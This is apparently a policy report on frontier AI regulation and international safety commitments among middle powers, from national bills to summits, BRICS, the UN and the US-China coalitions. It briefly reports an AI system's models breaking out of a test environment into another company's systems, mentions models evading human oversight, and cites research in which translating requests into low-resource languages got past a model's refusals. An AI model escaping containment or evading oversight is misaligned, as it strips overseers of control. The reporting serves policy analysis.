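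India's national cyber-emergency team requires companies to report cyber incidents within six hours, and its guidelines now list AI-assisted attacks among the incidents they must report. In August 2025 a committee of the Reserve Bank of India proposed adversarial testing and independent audits of AI in finance. The Reserve Bank could make those proposals mandatory without a new statute, and its treatment of Mastercard showed it is willing to stop companies that disobey. But its instructions would go to Indian banks, which would have to pass the demand on to American developers through their contracts, and a developer might prefer to lose the customer.

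### Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, published in February 2026, would directly require providers of AI systems to assess risks, in some cases before release, and submit to checks by state-accredited auditors. A new Artificial Intelligence Commissioner would hold enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues found only two bodies outside the EU that were created for AI and already hold such powers, both Emirati. The bill was still in committee at the end of July. Until parliament passes it, Kenya has only a national strategy and a code of practice. The strategy promises a channel for reporting incidents, but the government has not yet set it up.

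Nigeria's proposed duties are part of a larger bill, the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill of November 2025. It would require providers to assess risks, let a regulator accredit AI auditors and make the minister publish a yearly report on compliance. It contains no prohibitions on general-purpose AI and no duty to report incidents. It also defines generative AI by what it produces rather than what it can do, which would make it hard to single out the models that pose severe risks. Like Kenya's bill, it had not passed by the end of July.

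South Africa is the only jurisdiction in the sample with nothing in any of the four areas. The government withdrew its Draft National AI Policy in April 2026. South Africa's data protection law still applies when an AI system handles personal information, but it cannot be used to require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities.

The most demanding drafts in the sample come from Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, while countries with larger AI industries, such as Japan and Singapore, prefer voluntary rules. The researchers suggest that regulatory ambition may fall as industry grows, but they did not test this. One explanation would be that a government with no local developers upsets few domestic companies by drafting strict rules. If so, the drafts would also be a poor guide to what parliaments will pass. Chile's bill, which also follows the EU's model, met opposition from industry,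 academics and civil society, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not pushed it.

### The Emirates, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye

Schwab and colleagues recorded 32 provisions published by the United Arab Emirates, including 15 on evaluation and 10 of the sample's 24 prohibitions on capabilities. The country's federal ethics principles rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, which is close to what campaigners for red lines want, but the principles are advisory. No rule there requires anyone to report a serious AI incident.

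Measures from two other Emirati bodies carry more force. The central bank's guidance of February 2026 expects licensed financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The guidance is formally soft law, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. The Dubai International Financial Centre, the free zone that also chose strict privacy rules, restricts the commercial use of autonomous systems that process personal data and has set up a certification scheme to check compliance. Those restrictions are the only binding provisions the researchers found in the country. In June 2026 the government also created a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data with enforcement powers, so the federal rules may become stricter.

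Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had passed no general AI statute by the end of 2025. Indonesia's communications ministry sent companies and public bodies a circular on AI ethics in December 2023. The circular lists values such as safety, transparency and accountability, and leaves any penalties to existing laws. The ministry published a draft national roadmap for consultation in 2025.

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, SDAIA, published ethics principles in 2023 and generative AI guidelines for officials and the public in early 2024. The principles sort systems by risk, roughly as the EU does, but companies adopt them voluntarily and earn badges for doing so.

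Türkiye's parliament received a short AI bill in June 2024 whose penalties were closer to European practice. The highest fine, for prohibited uses, was 35 million lira or 7% of annual turnover. But the bill included little about what developers of general-purpose models would have to do, so there was little in frontier development that its heavy fines could penalize.

### Do EU rules travel with the model?

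If middle powers don't bind developers, the EU might. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to anyone who sells them in the EU, and developers may find it simplest to follow the rules everywhere, though whether they will is disputed.

In an April 2026 essay summarised by Schwab and colleagues, Christoph argues that AI compliance is divisible, meaning that a developer can meet strict rules in one market without meeting them everywhere. Under the GDPR, it made no economic sense for companies to run a second, weaker data system outside Europe. But an AI developer can sell the same trained model in Berlin and Jakarta, giving the German customer a full set of risk assessments and the Indonesian customer a page of terms. The second set of paperwork costs little because the developer has already paid for the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU may eventually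 require changes to the model itself, but thinks it must specify those changes early to have any effect.

Iradukunda, writing in 2025 for the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety, argues that a developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice will in effect apply it worldwide. The Code's safety measures apply to the model rather than the product built on it, and customising a model for each market would be expensive.

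Which of the two positions is right depends on the measure. Tests for dangerous capabilities clearly carry over to other countries, because a developer that learns through European testing that its model can help design a pathogen has that knowledge wherever it operates. Training a model to refuse certain requests also carries over, because the refusals become part of the weights. Filters that run on the developer's servers do not necessarily carry over, since the developer can switch them off for some countries. Documents and incident reports carry over least, because they go to the European AI Office and not to the ministry in Jakarta.

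In harder cases, the developer's choice depends on cost. Suppose a second, less restricted version of a model would cost $40 million to train and test. If a European safety measure would cost the developer $10 million in lost sales outside Europe, selling one version worldwide is cheaper. If the measure would cost $400 million, for example because it disables a capability that customers want, the developer has good reason to maintain two versions. In this invented example, European rules spread easily when they are cheap to follow and poorly when they are expensive. Unfortunately, a ban on a valuable but dangerous capability would be expensive to follow.

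A developer can also exclude the EU from a release. Meta's 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models gave no rights to users based in the EU. When Anthropic cut off foreign users in June 2026, it showed that a company can quickly sort customers by country, though it did so by withdrawing models rather than shipping different ones. Developers that publish their weights have less control over where their models are used, because anyone can copy the file across a border. The copies keep their safety training, but users can remove much of it by further training.

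Iradukunda's argument also has a narrower legal basis than it seems to. The detailed measures are in the Code, which is voluntary and which Meta refused to sign in 2025. According to Schwab and colleagues, companies are legally presumed to comply with the AI Act only if they follow harmonised standards, which the EU has not yet issued for these models. The EU has since deleted the Commission's power to make a code generally valid. A company that does not sign the Code can try to comply with the Act in another way, which may change the model less.

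Even if every developer followed the Code worldwide, it would be hard to attribute this to the EU. Companies had begun publishing safety frameworks before the EU duties applied, and California now requires large developers to do so. The Commission's power to impose fines is also too recent for any case to show how a developer responds when European rules become burdensome.

There is weaker evidence that governments copy the EU's rules. Outside South Korea, the jurisdictions in the sample that borrowed from the AI Act took its list of high-risk uses but not its category of general-purpose models. Brazil's bill comes closest, but it regulates general-purpose systems and leaves out the compute threshold. Korea set its own threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and to be covered a model must also be state of the art and pose severe risks. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations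 would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but fall outside Korea's class. Switzerland has legislated little because, an expert told the researchers, it counts on the reach of European law.

A middle power that takes Switzerland's approach may get safer models at no cost, but it doesn't gain knowledge of them or influence over them. As a partial remedy, Iradukunda suggests that governments could collect incident data using the categories in the EU's Code and share it with the AI Office, which can demand information from developers and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. Iradukunda acknowledges that the better-resourced partner would set the agenda. A withdrawal in Europe also would not oblige the developer to withdraw the model in Kenya.

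### Adoption, resistance, arbitrage or absence?

Middle powers have so far enacted few of the duties that define frontier safety. None of the six emerging economies in the table had a law in force that required a model developer to assess severe risks, test a model or report an incident. The same was true of Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye at the end of 2025. The reasons differ by country. India chose voluntary rules, South Africa abandoned a draft, and Brazil has a developed text that its deputies have not brought to a vote.

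Middle powers have set expectations for how AI is used, and courts in Brazil, platforms in India and banks in the Emirates all face consequences if they don't meet them. Leicht has argued that governments without a frontier developer should concentrate on deployment, and most of them already do. This focus is sensible for fraud, discrimination and fake campaign videos, but it does little about risks that users of a single application cannot see, such as a model's hidden ability to help with weapons.

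Resistance to regulation has been mostly domestic. The deputies who delayed Brazil's bill were not rejecting an international norm, and neither India nor the Emirates has used its law to oppose model testing. The bills in Kenya and Nigeria suggest that some governments would accept stronger duties than the American states impose, at least formally.

The mapping contains no example of a government offering frontier developers laxer rules, and Dubai's free zone did the opposite. But this is weak evidence against arbitrage, because the researchers collected duties and prohibitions. They would have missed laws that exempt foreign companies from rules, which are most likely to be laws written to attract data centres. A country with no duties for developers also has nothing to exempt them from. Arbitrage would be easier to detect if Brazil passed its bill and a neighbouring country then advertised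 that it had no such rules.

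## Which international AI safety commitments have middle powers joined?

Middle powers have signed far more international statements on AI safety than they have put into law. Six of the seven focus countries joined the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the first international statement on the dangers of frontier AI. But by mid-2025 none of the seven had signed the only treaty on AI, and none had helped found the network of government institutes that study how to test advanced models. The declarations have also become weaker. The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 has about three times as many signatories as Bletchley but does not contain the word "risk".

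### Who signed what

The declarations come from a series of summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park. South Korea and Britain hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi a year later. The table shows which focus countries signed, with Kenya and Nigeria for comparison. The Paris column uses the list France first published, and the New Delhi column uses the list the AI Impact Summit (2026) published with its declaration. The last two columns cover the Council of Europe's AI convention, as of July 2025, and the founding members of the institutes' network in November 2024.

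| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Council of Europe convention | Institute network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| UAE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Türkiye | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
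| South Africa | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The Seoul column refers to a statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU. Leaders issued a separate Seoul Declaration the day before, but only ten countries and the EU took part, and none of them is in the table.

A country missing from a list of signatories did not necessarily refuse to sign. The Bletchley text lists the countries represented at the meeting, and South Africa was not there. Brazil's absence from the Seoul statement is harder to interpret, because a country could attend that summit and choose not to sign, as China did. The New Delhi list also kept growing. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on the day of publication.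 The summit's own list has 87 countries, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave 89 countries and the EU a few days later, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on an Indian government information portal, gives 91 countries and organisations in all. Türkiye, South Africa or Nigeria may therefore have joined late.

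### What the earlier texts asked for

At Bletchley, governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and listed cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as the areas of greatest concern (Natorski 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). They also agreed that developers of frontier models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. The declaration created no duties, but it described the problem clearly, and China and the United States both signed it.

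The ministers in Seoul went further and agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe unless someone reduced it. Their examples were a model that meaningfully helps people build chemical or biological weapons and a model that can evade human oversight. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates all signed. This is the closest these governments have come to accepting a norm about dangerous capabilities. The ministers intended to develop proposals before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement set no thresholds.

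Companies made firmer promises in Seoul. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Only two of the sixteen came from any of the seven focus countries, and both were from Abu Dhabi. They were the AI company G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, the research centre that makes the Falcon models. Both have close ties to the Emirati state, so their pledges are some evidence of what the government will tolerate, although no Emirati law requires them to keep them. G42, which published its framework in February 2025, also depended on American chips and had reason to look trustworthy in Washington.

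The only binding treaty is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It opened for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they have some freedom in how they apply this to private companies, and national security activities are excluded. They must also assess and manage risks, though the convention does not single out frontier models. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that 16 parties had signed by July 2025. None belonged to what it calls the Global Majority, meaning countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have been economically marginalised. Türkiye, a Council of Europe member, had not signed either.

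Exclusion does not fully explain this. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped draft the convention, according to Okolo and Raji, but had still not signed it. Countries outside Europe can also join later, as eight did with the Council's data protection convention. Middle powers took a long time to pass and enforce data protection laws, so ten months is too short to conclude that they reject the treaty.

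Kenya was the only African founder of the network of AI safety institutes. The other founders were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The members compare testing methods and run joint tests, and their 2025 exercise on languages included Kiswahili. India announced its own safety institute in January 2025, two months after the network began. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Membership requires technical staff, so it shows more commitment than signing a declaration, but it imposes no duties on developers.

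### What is in the New Delhi Declaration

The New Delhi text has seven themes, which the Indian hosts called chakras. They include skills, access to AI resources, scientific research and energy efficiency. Only one, "Secure and Trusted AI", deals with safety, in two short paragraphs.

The section has only two parts. In the first, the endorsers describe secure, trustworthy and robust AI as "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". They recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. In the second, they recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can use.

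The declaration never uses the words "risk", "safety", "harm" or "frontier", but it uses "voluntary" ten times. Word counts are a crude measure, since "security" could cover the theft of model weights and "robust" could cover a model that malfunctions. But the declaration also gives developers no special responsibility, and it does not mention testing before release, the thresholds from Seoul or incident reporting. It includes none of the four measures that CSIS found in every framework it compared.

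Governments had largely settled the wording of the New Delhi Declaration before the summit opened on 16 February. The draft of 10 February in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is almost identical to the final text, so the discussions in New Delhi had little effect on it. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the text does not address the concentration of computing power and expertise in a few countries. That omission is striking for a summit about sharing the benefits of AI, and it suggests that the drafters avoided offending the powerful on access as well as on safety.

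The declaration loosely commits its endorsers to wider access. They took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to basic AI resources, and of a network to connect scientific institutions. Both are also voluntary. An Indian official could fairly argue that the summit created no stronger obligations on development than on safety.

India also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges that leading frontier developers and several Indian companies joined. The companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their AI systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve the testing of models in under-represented languages and cultural settings.

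Neither pledge concerns severe risks, and a company could keep both while releasing a model it had never tested for weapons capabilities. The language pledge could still help with safety. Researchers at Brown University showed in 2023 that translating a harmful request into a language such as Zulu could get past GPT-4's refusals. Testers in Delhi or Nairobi may find failures of this kind that testers in San Francisco would miss. But the pledge is about making models work well for more people, so it doesn't require companies to look for these failures. If a later summit added dangerous requests to the multilingual tests, countries without a frontier developer would have a real part in frontier safety.

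Experts disagreed about the value of the pledges. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security risks more urgently than ever in the corridors, but that the official outcome did not reflect this.

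### What BRICS agreed without Washington

The New Delhi text had to suit the United States. BRICS texts show what emerging economies write without American involvement. The group began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The United Arab Emirates joined in 2024, and BRICS (2025), the declaration of the Rio de Janeiro summit, welcomes Indonesia as a member and lists Nigeria and Kazakhstan as partner countries. Saudi Arabia had received an invitation but had not clearly confirmed that it was joining. Because China and Russia are members, BRICS texts don't represent the views of middle powers alone.

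At the Rio summit in July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance. They wanted the United Nations at the centre of it and insisted on each country's right to make its own rules. They also called for easier access to AI technology and "critical components", which presumably includes chips, and warned against technical standards that keep smaller companies and developing economies out of the market. The statement's guidelines exclude military AI.

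The statement covers danger more than the New Delhi Declaration does, though it is also much longer. The word "risk" appears in it ten times. The leaders promised to address "both immediate and long-term risks", subject to national policies, and to protect against malicious use. They want humans to keep ultimate authority over AI. But their examples of misuse are fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation, and they mention neither biological weapons nor models escaping their developers' control. They mention independent audits only as a remedy for bias.

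The last part of the statement calls for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The leaders asked for ethical research and responsible deployment. They worried that a few actors might control the technology, which could deepen inequality and create new forms of dependence. A Californian legislator and a Brazilian diplomat could agree that a handful of companies should not develop such systems unsupervised, but disagree about the remedy. The legislator would want safety tests, which don't reduce dependence, while the diplomat would also want a share of the technology, which doesn't make it safe.

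In May 2026 the group's foreign ministers reaffirmed their support for this statement, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. The case for doing more had become much stronger by the leaders' summit in New Delhi that September. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the heads of several leading laboratories had since called for slower development.

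The BRICS leaders' declaration hardly reflected this. Zhang (2026), in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, summarises its position on AI in one sentence about "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) adds that members called for international cooperation to keep AI safe, secure, inclusive and reliable. Mithun MK's opinion article for an Indian newspaper, *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026), criticises the declaration for offering no restraint on frontier development and for treating safety as one item in a list of desirable outcomes. He wanted India to propose a temporary pause that outsiders could verify, along with wider access to AI so that the pause would not preserve the lead of American and Chinese companies.

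One government, South Africa, asked for more at the same summit. Its president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for "the independent scientific evaluation of AI". Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) reports that he wanted to combine it with human control, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and safeguards that strengthen as capabilities increase. He also wanted investment in developing countries' own AI capacity.

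These proposals resemble Californian and European frontier law more closely than anything else a focus country's leader has put to BRICS. South Africa's government had withdrawn its draft AI policy five months earlier, and the country's law requires none of these things. A speech commits a government to little, and Ramaphosa did not explain who would evaluate which models or how the group would get access to American ones. But he was under no pressure from Washington or Brussels to make the proposals, and mandatory reporting was not already on the forum's agenda. The speech is therefore better evidence of a government's own preferences than a signature on a host's text.

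### The United Nations track

BRICS leaders also promised in 2025 to help put into operation two planned UN bodies, which the General Assembly created that August. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other participants, first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI or can impose duties on developers.

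The emerging economies' joint position on these bodies is more about who takes part than what the bodies should conclude. In their statement, BRICS leaders asked for meaningful roles for developing countries and for consensus-based processes, and said that fragmentation and duplication must be avoided "at all costs". Ramaphosa's proposed mechanism would be hard to reconcile with this if it only reviewed research, which the UN panel already does. It would add to the panel's work if its experts tested models themselves.

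Washington was the main opponent of the UN bodies. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The same month, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI in a speech at the New Delhi summit, according to Nolan. He urged other countries to build their own AI capability on American technology instead.

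The UN panel could give governments without their own testers information on frontier safety that neither the developers nor their home countries control. A norm that came out of the UN Dialogue would be hard to dismiss as a rule made by rich countries. But consensus tends to weaken the wording, and proposals for a binding treaty would face the same problem on a larger scale.

### Who moved the agenda away from frontier risk?

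On one reading, emerging economies shifted the focus of international AI commitments away from safety. India hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration dropped the word "risk", and had co-chaired the Paris summit a year earlier. Company pledges in New Delhi replaced promises about dangerous capabilities with ones about usage data and languages. BRICS leaders treat general AI mainly as a danger to equality. African governments also put development first in their own texts. Okolo and Raji note that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, alongside a proposed $60 billion fund for start-ups and infrastructure.

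The timing counts against this reading, because the governments that had led on frontier safety were already moving away from it by the time India took over as host. At the Paris summit, US Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain then refused to sign a statement that was already mild on frontier risk. Britain had mixed reasons, including a complaint that the text did not deal adequately with national security, but within days it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Policymakers told Nolan that the Paris summit had begun the shift from governance to commerce, and that New Delhi was a natural next step.

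The United States and the United Kingdom both signed the New Delhi declaration. Including Bletchley's language on catastrophic harm might have lost the American signature, and India, which wanted both the United States and China to sign, had good reason to leave it out. The declaration is therefore poor evidence of what India would have accepted. The larger number of signatories does not explain the omission, since the United States and China had both accepted the warning of catastrophe in 2023, and five of the focus countries agreed to work on thresholds in 2024. The biggest change by 2026 was in American policy.

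The emerging economies were also little involved in the earlier rules. A UN advisory body's 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that only the G7 countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries took part in none. Natorski similarly writes that only a few states participate continuously in the most important initiatives. Okolo and Raji object to inviting governments to sign texts after others have drafted them, and note that none of the first three AI summits had a host from the Global Majority.

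Exclusion explains why these governments might distrust the existing norms, but it does not show that they would write strong ones themselves. India had a chance to do so in New Delhi, under the American constraint, and BRICS had two chances without it. The BRICS texts mention risks and the need for human control but place no duties on developers. China, which has its own frontier developers, may have kept such duties out, but only South Africa is known to have asked for them.

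The second reading therefore better explains why the declarations became weaker, while the first is right about what most emerging economies prioritize when they draft the text. They have accepted frontier safety when others proposed it but treated it as optional when they wrote the agenda themselves. A government that wanted to revive the Seoul thresholds would first have to persuade Washington, but it would probably meet little opposition from Delhi or Brasília if it offered something on access in return.

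## How do middle powers respond when Washington and Beijing compete for them?

In 2026 the United States and China each gathered a group of countries around its own AI industry. India and the United Arab Emirates joined the American group, Brazil and Indonesia joined the Chinese one, and Kazakhstan joined both. Most of these governments are hedging by keeping ties with both powers to avoid depending on either. Neither group requires its members to adopt a frontier safety norm. The contest may still affect safety, because it influences whose models a country uses and how much its government fears losing access to them.

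### What the American group asks for

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of what AI depends on, from minerals and electricity to chips and models. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington think tank, lists seven original signatories (the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel) and a total of 25 by August 2026.

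Pax Silica's founding declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces in full, is non-binding. Its signatories want to coordinate how they protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern", and to build only data centres and networks that such countries do not control. In return, trusted partners can hope for access to the whole range of AI technology. Members also hear about shared investment opportunities, according to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

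The declaration does not contain the word "safety". It lists frontier models among the products on which partners might cooperate, and describes trustworthy AI systems as essential to security. But it mostly uses "trusted" to describe who supplies a technology rather than how a model behaves. The clause on data centres has some bearing on safety, since model weights would be at risk in a site controlled by a hostile government.

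The second American text, the AI Opportunity Statement, deals directly with regulation. The United States and 34 other countries signed it at a Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 June 2026. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduces the full text in *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment" and aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment". They also plan joint research and investment in data centres. The statement does not require them or AI developers to test models, publish safety frameworks or report incidents.

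MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement's wording is looser, with no promise to avoid strict rules, and a minister could argue that mandatory testing gives investors the confidence to put money into AI. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge of the initiative, gave a clearer American reading at the summit, saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

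India had accepted much the same terms in February, when it joined Pax Silica and signed a bilateral AI Opportunity Partnership with the United States. Helberg's description of the partnership text, reported by the Indian news agency ANI, matches the June statement almost phrase for phrase, including the aim to "champion" a pro-growth environment for builders and startups.

### What the Chinese group asks for

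China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to set it up in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is meant to be a permanent intergovernmental body with its own treaty. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives its purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

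Safety is one of the organisation's stated aims, but a very general one. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Forum Macao, which promotes trade between China and Portuguese-speaking countries, also lists joint research, narrowing gaps in access to AI and giving the Global South a larger role. None of these functions places a duty on AI developers.

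Technical standards are the most likely route by which WAICO could affect frontier safety, because a standard can set out how to test a model. In July, a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative to pool model-testing resources worldwide, but it did so at a UN summit and outside WAICO. Support for open-source AI could work against safety if it led more developers to publish the weights of dangerous models. WAICO's programme will show which of these matters more. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* describes China's bid for leadership in AI governance as still more aspirational than effective.

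Membership has grown since the ceremony. Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* put the total at 38 in November. Ratification has barely begun. China became the first member to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)).

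The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. He thinks this should let the organisation start work early, but that its future will be in doubt unless many more members ratify. To leave, a member must give at least a year's written notice and still meet the obligations it has already taken on. A government that signs in Shanghai therefore takes on little at first, and somewhat more if it ratifies.

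### Where the focus countries stand

| | Pax Silica, as of June 2026 | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| India | Signed in February 2026 | Stayed out |
| United Arab Emirates | Signed | Not a known member |
| Brazil | No | Founding member |
| Indonesia | No | Founding member |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Unclear |
| Türkiye | No | Unclear |
| South Africa | No | Unclear |
| Kazakhstan | Signed in June 2026 | Founding member |

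Three entries are unclear because official and press accounts name only some of the founders. China's foreign ministry, RCC and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters story, together name 14 of the 29. Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and South Africa are not among the 14, but ten African and twelve Asian states signed, so some of the three may be members.

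India's decision to join Pax Silica is less one-sided than it looks. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026), a commentary for the think tank Carnegie India, links the decision partly to access to chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration put India in a second tier of countries whose companies needed licences for advanced chips. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, and Pax Silica went further by offering trusted partners, at least on paper, the full range of American technology without licences. Bhandari still expects India to hedge against dependence on the United States. If India excluded Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, he thinks it would do so for its own reasons, as it did with the telecoms company Huawei.

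Staying out of WAICO set India apart from several other BRICS members, which had joined. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, suggests that India stayed out because of security concerns and geopolitical alignment, and warns that it could become isolated from debates on AI norms.

Brazil and Indonesia hedge in the other direction. Brazil sent a cabinet minister, Esther Dweck, to the ceremony in Shanghai, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). But a month earlier it had attended the G7 summit in France as a partner country, alongside India and Kenya. Indonesia joined WAICO a year after making its digital trade concessions to Washington. Each government gave one power what it wanted on one subject and avoided committing itself on others.

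The Emirates attended the launch of Pax Silica in December but was not among the first signatories. It had signed by June. It also belongs to BRICS and works with China on AI, which worries American officials, but its data centres need American chips. Its signature probably reflects that dependence more than its views on regulation.

### The draft letter against dual membership

Kazakhstan's double membership alarmed Washington. In mid-August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling countries to choose. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, which carried the Reuters story, the draft is addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, a wider group than the members of Pax Silica. The draft states that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and describes Pax Silica as a commitment that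 a country could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

Reuters could not determine when Washington would send the letter or whether officials would change it first, and the State Department refused to comment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) still treated it as an undated draft on 8 September. The only evidence of an American policy against dual membership is therefore one leaked text, which gave little guidance to a country that wanted to test the policy.

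The draft does not name China, and Brookings points out that the wording could cover projects unrelated to Beijing. If India, Japan and Germany, all members of Pax Silica, set up a joint institute to test frontier models, Washington could call the institute duplicative and its expectations conflicting. The clause could then discourage the safety cooperation that is easiest for countries without a frontier developer. China has so far taken the easier position for a newcomer and invited more countries to join.

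### The June cut-off

American technology became much less dependable in June 2026. Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive requiring the company to get government approval before giving foreign nationals access to Mythos or Fable, a more limited public version (FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026)). The directive applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States.

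Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, which is evidently harder than sorting them by country. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, until the government lifted the controls at the start of July. The administration also held back the public release of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, but later dropped that restriction too.

The official reason for the restrictions was security. According to Anthropic's account in The National, Commerce officials feared that someone might compromise the models and misuse them. Helberg described a careful approach meant to protect "friends and partners" from cyberattacks. Anthropic was also in a political quarrel with the government. It had refused to remove protections from its technology, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it. The quarrel cannot fully explain the restrictions,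 because the government restricted OpenAI as well.

The directive made no exception for citizens of India and the Emirates, although both countries had joined Pax Silica and signed a text that held out the prospect of access to the full range of AI technology. In March, Bhandari had urged Washington to assure its partners that it would not withdraw technology arbitrarily.

Governments nevertheless kept joining Pax Silica. At the Washington summit on 25 and 26 June, while the directive was still in force, ten new partners signed the declaration, including Kazakhstan, Germany and the EU. That brought the total to 24, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The National asked Helberg about Anthropic and got no answer, but a State Department official said that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance,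 and that the coalition rested on that understanding.

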